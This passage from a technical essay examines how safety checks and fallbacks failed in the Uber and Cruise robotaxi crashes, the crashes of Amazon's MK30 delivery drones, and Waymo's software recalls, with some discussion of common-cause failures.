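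After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it could predict pedestrians crossing anywhere and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed. The company then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. In the simulation, the software classified the woman as a pedestrian at about 290 feet, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact, which prevented the crash.

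That result is encouraging, but the simulation does not show which change produced it. The new version identified her correctly 4.5 seconds before impact, which the old one never did, so better classification may explain much of the improvement. The simulation also replayed a hazard that the engineers by then knew in detail.

### One second without braking

The software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then deliberately did not brake for one second. Uber called this action suppression.

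A situation counted as an emergency if preventing a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared or a jerk of more than 5 metres per second cubed. Jerk is the rate at which deceleration changes, so limiting it limits how suddenly a car can brake. During the one-second suppression, the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. The car did not alert the operator when the suppression began.

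If the hazard was still there afterwards, the software calculated whether braking within both limits could prevent the collision. If so, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. If not, the car sounded an alert and began to slow gently, but it did not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

These rules work badly together. An emergency already requires more braking than the limits allow, and the required braking increases after another second at nearly the same speed. So unless the other person moves out of the way, an emergency almost always ends with the alert and the gentle slowdown. In Tempe, the alert sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

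The crash was unavoidable 1.2 seconds before impact only because of the software's limits. The car was then about 73 feet from the point of impact. Police tests found that it could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 68 feet if the brakes had taken hold at once. Real brakes take a moment to engage, so the car might still have hit her, but at low speed.

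The limit on jerk was the more serious restriction because it meant the brakes needed up to 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 metres per second squared, longer than the time left. By a rough calculation, the car would have hit her at 30 to 35 miles per hour even if it had immediately braked as hard as both limits allowed. Uber later raised the jerk limit to 20 metres per second cubed, which would have reduced the impact speed to the low twenties.

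Uber said it had introduced the suppression because false alarms could make a car brake violently when it didn't need to. This was a reasonable concern. The company's records list 37 other crashes and incidents with self-driving test cars between September 2016 and March 2018, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car, although the records don't show how many of these followed needless braking. The F-16's ground-collision system also waits to avoid false alarms, but it still leaves enough time for its recovery to work.

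When Uber resumed testing, it removed the suppression and reported no increase in false alarms. But it tested only on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, so the result may not apply at 45.

### The brakes that Uber switched off

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Uber's system switched both off whenever it was driving. According to the two companies, the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and were likely to interfere with each other, and the brake module had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

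Volvo simulated the crash with its own system switched on, in 20 variations of the woman's speed and angle. The car warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake 1.4 seconds before. In 17 variations it slowed enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at less than 10 miles per hour.

Volvo had an interest in a good result, and it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. It also rated the pedestrian function only for speeds up to 43 miles per hour, which was about the car's speed at that moment. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, reached a similar conclusion using a real car of the same model and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably before hitting it. A simpler system would probably have prevented the death or made the impact much less severe. Uber later changed its radar frequency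 and worked with Volvo on rules for which system's braking command takes priority, so that both systems could run together.

### The operator as fallback

With the Volvo system off and hard braking suppressed, the operator was the only remaining protection. She was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start braking in time.

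The investigators named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation as the probable cause. They listed three contributing factors at Uber, which they attributed to its inadequate safety culture: poor assessment of safety risks, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to address operators' complacency. They also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

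The operator was part of the safety design, which also assumed that a person with little to do would stay alert for the rare moment when she was needed. Research that the NTSB cites shows that people are very poor at this. They also detect failures less well as failures become rarer, so better automation can make the human fallback worse.

Uber also had direct evidence against the assumption. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its phone policy, although it rarely checked the video from inside its cars. In the autumn of 2017, it also reduced the crew from two people to one.

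The NTSB expected gaps in a system still under development and did not fault Uber for them. It concluded that the risk depended on the other layers of protection. Uber had removed or weakened several of these, each for a practical reason.

### The San Francisco timeline

The main evidence about the second crash comes from a document that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator. It contains a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel on the company's conduct and a partly redacted technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Cruise paid for both. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) merged the two timelines and drew more critical conclusions.

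On the evening of 2 October 2023, the Cruise car and a Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. Nobody was in the Cruise car. After the light turned green, a woman started crossing the far side of the intersection against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, probably because of oncoming traffic. The times in the table count from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

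| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman steps into the crosswalk |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 22 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The Cruise car stops |
| 1.83 | It moves off again with her underneath |
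| 5.8 | A fault check makes it begin to stop |
| 8.8 | It comes to rest |

The software tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly before they collided, and their predicted paths suggested a collision about two seconds before it happened. But the software checked these paths only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own path, and Exponent found that it did not account for the possibility that the Nissan would hit her. It therefore had no basis for predicting that she would end up back in the Cruise car's lane.

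Analysts disagree about whether the Cruise car could have avoided her. Exponent calculated that the car needed to begin braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, and concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman replies that the car could have avoided her completely if it had braked as soon as she entered its lane. That would have required a reaction time of zero, which is unreasonable to expect of any machine, though the car took about half a second to react.

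His stronger criticism is that the car more than doubled its speed, from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles per hour, while the woman was crossing its lane. It accelerated because the software predicted that she would have left the lane before the car arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. A slower car would have had more time to respond to whatever happened next, including events nobody had modelled.

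### Why the car moved again

According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car's software chose a response after every collision based on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases the car would pull over out of traffic, and in others it would stop and stay where it was.

In San Francisco, the woman was lying low and close to the front of the car, where the lidars, sensors that measure distance with laser light, could barely detect her. Only her raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, was in view. The software wrongly placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. It then pulled the car over instead of making the emergency stop it would have made for a frontal impact.

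The map also had an error. The car was already in the outermost lane, which met the location requirement for pulling over, but the map had mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software did not accept the position. Exponent treats the side-impact error as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. If either error had been absent, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

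The car's failure to recognise the woman as a pedestrian did not affect this choice. After a collision, the software treated every object other than a vehicle or another large object as a possible person. The car had just hit such an object and no longer had an accurate position for it, which was enough information to justify caution, but it moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

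### What a fallback assumes

The state that a fallback is meant to reach is called a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the standard definition requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, so the risk need not be minimal. The definition also barely addresses the danger of moving the car to a stopping place, even if that place is safe.

Cruise had good reasons to want its cars out of the way. A stationary car in a traffic lane can cause a rear-end collision or block an ambulance, and Cruise cars had already obstructed emergency crews in San Francisco. Pulling over reduces these risks. But whoever chooses it also assumes that nobody is under the car. Every fallback depends on some assumption of this kind:

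| Fallback | What has to be true | Example where it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Pull over | nobody is under the car or in its way | San Francisco |
| Stop in the lane | traffic behind can stop in time | a heavy truck close behind |
| Hand over to a person | the person is alert and has time to act | Tempe |

A fallback therefore depends on assumptions about hazards, which its designers can get wrong in the same ways as the rest of the model. In this case, the rule for side impacts relied on the assumption that a person hit from the side would not end up under the car. This is doubtful even when the software locates the impact correctly, because someone who falls against the side of a moving car can go under its rear wheels.

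As in the two-object example, a formal proof might not have helped. A proof that the car never touches a tracked object while pulling over would still have held while the car dragged the woman, because the software was no longer tracking her.

Koopman recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for a remote human before it moves, and that it not move at all until it has located every nearby pedestrian and cyclist. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds, but it was already moving by then. One of them said in an internal interview that they could "see and hear the bumps". Waiting those few seconds might have prevented the dragging with little delay to traffic.

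But it would have helped only if the assistants had judged the situation correctly. Notes from an internal meeting the next morning indicate that the remote team had classified the event as a minor collision. The law firm couldn't interview the assistants, so it's unclear how much they understood at the time.

### The check that ended the motion

The car could have travelled up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop, but it travelled about 20 because the woman's body resisted its movement. The traction control system responded 3.8 seconds after the impact. The rotation of the left rear wheel then diverged from that of the other three, and at 5.8 seconds the difference triggered a fault state that made the car stop.

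The software still did not detect a person. The diagnostic indicated a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to a passage from the Quinn Emanuel report that appears in The Autopian's *Internal Report Shows Cruise Didn't Think Its Robotaxi Dragging a Pedestrian Was a Big Enough Deal to Fix the Cars*. The response was correct even though the diagnosis was wrong.

This check deserves credit. Like the monitor in the quadrotor's fan test, it compared quantities that should agree, and it stopped the car when they did not, so it did not need a list of everything that can get caught under a car.

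In San Francisco, the check took four seconds from when the car started moving, and the car took another three to stop. Exponent describes the final stop as immediate, but Koopman notes that Cruise's definition of this fault state calls for a gradual one. The outcome also depended on how serious the software judged the fault to be. Cruise also defines a less serious fault state, in which the car pulls over to the side of the road. If the software had chosen that state, the car might have continued the same dangerous manoeuvre. If a wheel had not caught the woman's legs, the wheels might have kept turning at matching speeds, and the check might not have detected a fault.

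### A missing hazard and a misapplied fallback

The main gap in Tempe was a missing hazard. The software had no expectation that people would cross where there was no crosswalk, and its other rules prevented it from learning this from the woman's movement. In San Francisco, the hazard model did include collisions with pedestrians, as well as a suitable response, which was to stop and stay. The software applied a different response that was suitable only for other cases. (The first impact there did involve an omission, since the software didn't consider that another car might hit someone.)

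The repairs also differed. Uber had to make its software account for a new kind of pedestrian behaviour and retain past observations for longer. Cruise updated the software that detects collisions and selects the response, and it told the regulator that a car with the update would have remained stationary on 2 October. The Cruise car's list of hazards already included the right one, so adding more would not have fixed the problem.

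Both cars also lost information they already had. Uber's software erased the woman's earlier positions. Cruise's software tracked the woman in San Francisco for more than half a minute, then only intermittently after the Nissan hit her. When the Cruise car hit her, the software was relying on a poor recent track. Koopman describes the car's behaviour as consistent with "forgetting" that a pedestrian was nearby. In both cases, the software would have had a reason to be cautious if it had followed a rule that a person who drops out of tracking is probably still close by.

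Neither crash required a component to break. The Uber car reported no sensor or system failures, and Exponent found no hardware or software faults that could have contributed. The systems mostly did what their designers had specified, so tests for broken parts would not have revealed the problem.

### Causes and frequencies

Investigations like these are very good at establishing how a failure happened. The Tempe data show which rule produced each wrong prediction, and the San Francisco data show a restart that took less than a tenth of a second to begin. Investigators can also rerun a crash with one element changed, as Volvo did. But the evidence varies in quality. The NTSB is independent, although it relied on data from Uber. Exponent worked for Cruise, and Koopman advises readers to assume that both reports present the company as favourably as possible.

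A single crash gives little evidence of how often its cause will lead to harm. Engineers at Cruise asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive reportedly called the crash an extremely rare "edge case", and the cars stayed on the road. Three weeks later, California suspended the company's permits, partly because it accused Cruise of concealing the dragging. Cruise then recalled the software on 950 vehicles and estimated that a similar failure with a risk of serious injury could occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

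Cruise based this estimate on past driving data and simulations. Its fleet had driven a little over 5 million miles, too few to do much to confirm or refute it. One such event in 5 million miles is compatible with a true rate from one in about 900,000 miles to one in about 200 million, at 95 percent confidence. The problem would still matter at the rate Cruise estimated, because a fleet that drove a billion miles a year would have 10 to 100 of these collisions annually.

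Larger collections of incidents help only if they count the right thing. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of an investigation by the US vehicle-safety regulator, covers 2,759 reports that Cruise had identified. Of these, 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian, including five collisions, three of them with injuries. The summary gives no mileage, so these figures can't be turned into a rate per mile. Quinn Emanuel had described the October crash as the first pedestrian injury in more than 5 million miles, which is hard to reconcile with three injury collisions unless the two counts cover different periods or fleets. The regulator closed the case in January 2025, after Cruise had stopped operating, so no later driving will settle the question.

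Accident reports and recall records, including Waymo's, also leave out the times when the same design choices helped. Uber's suppression of braking may have prevented rear-end collisions, and Cruise's cars may have pulled over safely after many minor impacts. The two investigations therefore provide strong evidence that these rules can cause serious harm, but they cannot show whether the rules caused more harm than they prevented.

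## Delivery-drone crashes and the checks that missed them

The Tempe and San Francisco investigations each examined one crash in depth. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone has a longer accident history, but investigators have published less about each case. Between December 2024 and November 2026, at least eight MK30s crashed or hit something, in six incidents. On two occasions, two drones failed in the same way within minutes of each other.

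The MK30 takes off vertically on six propellers, then cruises on wings at up to 73 miles per hour, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. It drops a package of up to 5 pounds from about 13 feet and flies back to base. The drone itself can weigh up to 82 pounds. Like the two cars, it relies on checks and fallback manoeuvres, and none of the published accounts of its crashes mentions a formal proof.

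### Power cut at 217 feet

On 16 December 2024, Amazon was testing new software at its range in Pendleton, Oregon. One MK30 drone dropped a package at a dummy house, returned to its landing pad and cut power to all six propellers while it was still 217 feet up. Four minutes later, a second MK30 did the same at 183 feet. Bloomberg reported these details in an article that SupplyChainBrain reprinted as *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes*.

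The NTSB gave the probable cause of one of the crashes as "an improper altitude indication from a recent software update", according to a copy of the finding in RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30*. DroneDJ's *Amazon delivery drones crashed after mistaking rain for ground* (2025) quotes an NTSB statement that the drones "erroneously determined they had touched down". According to Bloomberg's description of the agency's documents, the false altitude came from the lidar that measures the distance to the ground. So there is good evidence for the main sequence of events: after a software update, the software mistook false lidar readings for a landing and shut down the propellers.

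It is less clear whether rain caused the false readings. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that, according to the NTSB, the update had made the sensors more prone to errors in rain. But according to FLYING, the NTSB's final report records no rain in the area that day. A weather station can miss a light shower, so the accounts may be compatible, but nobody has publicly reconciled them.

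Of the four parts of the hazard model, only sensing failed. Cutting power is the right action on the ground, and the software correctly followed its rule for a landed drone. Improving that rule would not have helped as long as the software accepted a false altitude.

A separate problem affected the same measurement in Arizona, where Amazon found that dust could disturb the altitude sensor. The company stopped deliveries in January 2025 to fix this with a software update, according to NBC Connecticut's *Amazon resumes drone deliveries after two-month pause*. Amazon said the Oregon crashes were not the main reason for the pause. It also argued, in a statement carried by Drone News Africa, that test flights are supposed to push aircraft past their limits. That's fair, and it is much better to find such a fault over a closed range than over a customer's house. But Amazon found the dust problem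 only after the drone had begun flying in the desert.

### The missing landing switch

Amazon's previous drone, the MK27, had a lidar and two squat switches, which were metal prongs under the body that pushed in when the drone touched the ground. One person familiar with the design told Bloomberg that the software confirmed a landing only if two of the three sensors agreed. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30.

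Under that rule, the two switches would have outvoted a false lidar reading at 217 feet, because both would still have been hanging free. Three people familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that the switches might have prevented the crashes. Amazon called the reporting misleading and said it was "irresponsible" to assume that replacing one system with another would have prevented a past accident. It also said that it had found ways to replicate the removed sensors, that the MK30 was safer and more reliable than its predecessors, and that regulators had validated the design.

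If the account of the voting rule is correct, the switches would probably have prevented these two crashes. That doesn't mean the MK27 was safer overall. It was designed to be able to land in customers' gardens, where reliably detecting contact with the ground matters more. One of Bloomberg's sources suggested that the change in delivery method might explain why the switches were removed.

The vote could also have failed if mud or ice had jammed both switches in the pushed-in position, because they would have outvoted a correct lidar. Sha and his co-authors raised a similar objection to voting among copies of a program.

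After the crashes, Amazon changed the altitude system to use "multiple sensor inputs" and said an errant lidar reading could no longer cause an accident. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approved the changes in March 2025. Amazon declined to explain how the system works, so outsiders cannot tell whether its inputs could all be wrong for the same reason.

### A crane raised after the morning scan

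On 1 October 2025, two MK30s hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, on a clear, calm morning. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that republishes the agency's records, has the factual narrative for each drone. Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 | The mobile crane arrives at a building site |
| 6:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area and finds no obstruction |
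| 7:30 to 8:00 | The crane goes up |
| 9:47 | The first drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 9:49 | It hits the crane |
| 9:56 | The second drone leaves |
| 9:58 | It hits the crane |

Ground crews normally scanned the area twice a day, in the morning and around midday. The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet. The crane had been standing for about two hours when the first drone arrived, and the next scan was a couple of hours away.

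The ground check failed because the hazards listed in its hazard model were no longer current. Amazon sent out crews because it knew that obstacles could appear near its routes. But the list of obstacles from the morning scan was out of date within about an hour, and the procedure relied on it until midday.

The drone's own detection system should have been a second line of defence. According to FLYING, the MK30 is designed to begin a "safe contingent landing" when it meets unexpected obstacles, weather or air traffic. It switches from forward to vertical flight and uses its onboard perception system to look for a clear place to land. Amazon has tested this with obstructed landing zones and fog. This general description doesn't establish that the system could recognise a crane boom at cruising speed, although a crane in the flight path seems to be an unexpected obstacle.

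The NTSB's narratives don't explain why the drones failed to avoid the crane or give a probable cause. The designers may have relied on the ground crews to handle fixed structures at cruising height, which would be another gap in the listed hazards and would call for a new detection requirement. Or the system may have been meant to detect the boom and failed, a sensing error that would call for better sensors or recognition software.

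The flight data do not show whether either drone tried to avoid the boom. The first drone's data end at about 200 feet, just west of the crane. The second drone dropped from 200 to 60 feet in its last four seconds. But it was flying east and was last recorded about 160 feet east of the crane, so the drop may have been its fall after the impact.

### Seven minutes to stop the second drone

The second drone left the delivery centre more than seven minutes after the first drone's data ended, according to the second narrative on NTSB Reports, which suggests that it was not too close behind to be warned. It had been switched on since 9:40 and had already done its flight checks. A police sergeant quoted in DroneXL's *Amazon Resumes Drone Deliveries Days After Tolleson Crane Crash and Fire* (2025) had said the drones were believed to have been flying "back to back".

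The narrative contains no explanation of why Amazon's staff or software let the second drone leave after the first had crashed. Perhaps nobody yet knew about the crash, or perhaps they knew but no rule connected it to the next flight. The second drone took a similar route based on the same morning scan.

Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the next day and said they would resume the day after (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*, Reuters). Its internal review found no fault in the system, according to Particle.news' *Amazon Restarts Tolleson Drone Deliveries After Two MK30s Hit Crane*, and the company added visual inspections for moving obstructions. But the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into the same obstacle seemed to indicate "a systemic problem".

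Both views could be right. The drones may have worked exactly as designed, as the Uber car mostly did in Tempe, and the design may still have been inadequate. More frequent inspections would shorten the time a new crane goes unnoticed. If crews scan every five hours, an obstacle that appears at a random time stands for two and a half hours on average before the next scan. Hourly scans would cut the average to 30 minutes, but a drone could still hit a new crane before the next scan unless it detected the crane itself.

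### A descent onto a cart and two cables

In February 2025, Amazon tested the safe contingent landing in Pendleton with two hazards at once. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) describes how staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above an MK30 hovering there. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended to avoid it, but hit the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

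The fallback action was wrong here because descending was a good response to the drone above only if the space below was clear. The crash resembles the two-object example, in which a filter steers a robot away from one object and into another. In this case, though, Amazon's staff knew about the combination of hazards and had placed the second object there to test for it, which is how such a gap should be found.

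On 18 November 2025, an MK30 in Waco, Texas, clipped an internet cable in a customer's garden as it climbed away after a delivery. It made a safe contingent landing with some damage to its propellers, and nobody was hurt. The NTSB classified this as a "non-action event" and did not investigate, but the FAA did.

A year later, on 20 November 2026, another MK30 hit a cable in Huntington Woods, Michigan, just after delivering a bottle of shampoo (Jackson and Cooper, 2026, *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo*, CNN). The drone lost a propeller, came down on a neighbour's garage or shed and became entangled in power lines, according to the Machine Record's *An Amazon Prime Air delivery drone struck a fiber-optic cable*. The FAA has opened an investigation.

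In both cases, the drone descended to deliver its package without hitting the cable, then hit it while climbing. It's not yet clear whether the drones' software failed to detect the cables or was not designed to look for them during the climb. Amazon knew about the hazard after Waco, so the Michigan crash was not a complete surprise.

Another MK30 crashed into an apartment building in Richardson, Texas, in February 2026. Amazon said at the time that it was investigating the cause, according to AVweb's *Amazon Drone Crashes Into Texas Apartment Building*. Without a published cause, that crash can't be assigned to any part of the hazard model. The others sort as follows:

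| Incident | What went wrong | Part of the hazard model |
|---|---|---|
| Pendleton, December 2024 | a false altitude registered as a landing | sensing |
| Pendleton, February 2025 | the drone descended onto a cart | fallback action |
| Tolleson, October 2025 | the morning scan was out of date | listed hazards; the onboard failure is unexplained |
| Waco and Huntington Woods | the drone hit a cable on the climb | sensing or listed hazards |

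An accident rate cannbe calculated from these incidents because, as of late November 2025, Amazon had not published a delivery total since passing 100 deliveries in 2023. Its target is 500 million deliveries a year by 2030. At that volume, even one crash per million deliveries would mean 500 crashes a year.

### Checks that fail together

A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats several components that were supposed to back each other up. Suppose each of two altitude sensors falsely reports a landing on one flight in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on the same flight about once in a million flights. But if a tenth of each sensor's errors come from a cause that affects both, such as a faulty software update, both will be wrong about once in 10,000 flights, a hundred times as often.

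A third sensor of the same kind would help very little. It would reduce the independent part of the risk to one in a billion or less, but the shared cause would still produce a false landing about once in 10,000 flights. Engineers who count only the sensors would greatly overestimate the protection.

A second check is useful only if it can be right when the first is wrong. Rain or dust that causes a false reading in one lidar is likely to cause one in another beside it, and fog can affect both a lidar and a camera. A squat switch responds to physical contact, so airborne dust is unlikely to trigger it. A barometer, which estimates height from air pressure, is too imprecise to detect touchdown, but it could easily have shown that a drone at 217 feet was not on the ground.

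Different sensors don't help if the checks share an assumption. Suppose Amazon had compared each planned route with a map, and a separate program on board had checked the drone's position against the same map during the flight. If the map had come from the 6:58 scan, both checks would have approved a flight into the crane, even if the sensors were perfect and separate teams had written the two programs.

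If the software cuts power only when two independent sensors agree, false shutdowns become rarer, but so do correct ones, and the propellers may keep spinning after a real landing. This is a serious risk for a drone that lands beside customers. The risk is smaller for the MK30, which normally lands only at Amazon's own sites, so its software can require more evidence before it cuts power.

A fleet-wide rule could keep the other drones on the ground whenever one is lost without explanation. This check would not depend on the drone's sensors or the morning's map, and nobody would have to identify the crane first. In Tolleson, there would have been seven minutes to apply the rule if someone had noticed the loss. It would be less useful for drones already in the air, because they have to land eventually, and in Oregon the fault appeared during the landing sequence.

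## Robotaxi recalls as a record of hazards found in service

Amazon has published little about how its drones' checks failed. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi subsidiary, has to disclose more because US law requires manufacturers to report safety defects to NHTSA, which publishes the reports. Waymo owns all its cars and updates their software itself, so it has often finished the repair before it files the report.

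Waymo filed at least eight recalls between February 2024 and November 2026:

| Filed | Vehicles | What prompted the recall | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 444 | two cars hit the same towed pickup | software |
| June 2024 | 672 | a car hit a utility pole | software and map |
| May 2025 | 1,212 | 16 collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers | software |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | cars passed stopped school buses | software |
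| May 2026 | 3,791 | a car detected floodwater and drove on | limits on where and when cars drive |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | 13 entries into freeway construction zones | software and operating procedures |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | 11 entries into closed freeway lanes | no freeway driving for now |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | cars did not stay stopped for police hand signals | software |

The second column gives the number of cars that ran the software, whether or not they failed. It also shows that the fleet has grown about tenfold in under three years.

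### A truck, a pole and some gates

In December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car came up from behind and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the software may have wrongly predicted how a vehicle towed this way would move.

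Waymo called this arrangement of vehicles exceptionally rare, and it probably is. But all the cars ran the same software, so any Waymo car that came up behind the pickup was likely to make the same mistake. As with the two drones and the crane in Tolleson, the first collision did not make the next one less likely.

The second recall followed a low-speed collision with a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley in May 2024. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists four conditions that all had to be true for such a collision:

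- The pole stood within the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception software gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path, for example because the car was pulling over.
- Nothing else near the pole would have made the car keep away.

Waymo doesn't define the damage score, which presumably estimates how much harm hitting the object would do. The software could therefore detect the pole and still treat it as something the car need not avoid. The other conditions are not rare in alleys, where poles often stand beside the lane without a kerb. Waymo improved the car's response to poles and added the missing edges to its map, so either repair could prevent a collision if the other failed.

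The third problem took much longer to lead to a recall. When NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024, it had records of seven collisions with gates and chains, the first from December 2022. Waymo later told the regulator about nine more. Waymo had already identified the weakness and was working on it, and by 26 December 2024 every car had new software. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo decided on a recall only in May 2025, to meet its reporting obligations. The company says the update "significantly reduced" the likelihood of such collisions, but doesn't claim to have eliminated them. It attributes them to how the software detected the barriers or how it responded, but doesn't say how many had each cause.

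### How a better-behaved car came to pass school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out, and wait until the bus turns off the lights and retracts the arm. Waymo's software had a rule for this and another to avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses.

Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the two rules came into conflict while cars were waiting for school buses. The software could classify a waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car then drove past the bus to clear the way.

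The rule about blocking had not caused this problem until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes concluded that a waiting car was blocking someone. Engineers who tested only the predictions, or only the two rules with the old predictions, could easily have missed the problem. A formal proof about the old software would have had the same weakness, because it would have relied on predictions that the update replaced.

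The first event Waymo traced to this behaviour happened on 22 September. Police or school officials issued 12 citations for it between 25 September and 14 November, and there were no collisions. Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November and filed the recall on 10 December. The new software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over staying stopped for the bus. At the time, Waymo said it believed the fix was sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in school districts, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

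Robotaxis continued to pass school buses. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle in its direction to stop for a bus that was loading students. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary NTSB account, the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

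The December recall addressed a different cause. In January the car stopped correctly and recognised that it might be looking at a school bus, but the remote assistant it relied on gave the wrong answer. As in San Francisco, remote assistance could help only if the person judged the scene correctly. When a school bus's lights may be flashing, a cautious rule could keep the car stopped until both the remote assistant and the car's own sensors indicate that the signals are off.

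### Did the school-bus remedy work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the regulator's document, RQ26006. NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents", and "a majority" of those in its earlier investigation occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo says every car had the fix. The regulator keeps the total confidential. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), NHTSA will also examine what caused the later incidents.

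Whether the majority counts against the fix depends on how long each period was. The faulty release had been in wide use for about nine weeks when Waymo completed the fix, and roughly 36 weeks of school passed between the fix and the query. If NHTSA counted incidents from the whole period, most of them could have come after the fix even if the weekly number had fallen by almost three-quarters. The fleet also grew, which would add incidents even if each car performed better.

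Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is a good sign for the current software but makes the original fix look worse. If almost all the later incidents happened between mid-November and the start of March, they happened in about 12 school weeks. A majority of the incidents could have come from those weeks only if the weekly number fell by no more than about a quarter. However, incidents may have occurred without citations, and NHTSA has not published the dates that would settle this.

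The public figures from Austin don't resolve it either. Topka (2025) noted in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA to Waymo on 24 November, that the city's school district had documented 19 violations by then. Education Week (2026) gives 23 by late January and reports that the district said violations had continued after the recall. So most of the Austin incidents known in January had occurred before the fix or within days of it, though the two months afterwards included the winter holidays. If NHTSA's count is right, many of its incidents must have happened later or in other cities.

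### Water that the car detected

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40 mph speed limit came to floodwater that no car could safely drive through. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on.

Flooded lanes were on the list of hazards and the sensors detected them, but the software lacked a suitable response. Waymo describes the defect as a tendency on faster roads to slow but not stop for a potentially impassable flooded lane. It doesn't explain why speed mattered. One plausible reason is that the designers wanted stronger evidence before allowing a stop on a fast road, where a stopped car may be hit from behind.

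The depth of the water is also hard to judge from its surface. The software therefore has to decide without knowing whether it faces a puddle or a flood, and the decision depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that driving into deep water is 50 times as bad as stopping for a shallow puddle. If p is the probability that the water is too deep, stopping is the better choice when

50p > 1 − p,

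which means when p is above about 2 percent. A car that waits until deep water is more likely than not would drive on far too often. The factor of 50 is only an illustration, and traffic close behind would lower it. But better detection alone would not have repaired a response that tolerated too much risk.

On the same day, Waymo narrowed the operating domain but left the response unchanged. It used weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall lists the remedy as missing, and the agency required Waymo to submit an amended report describing one.

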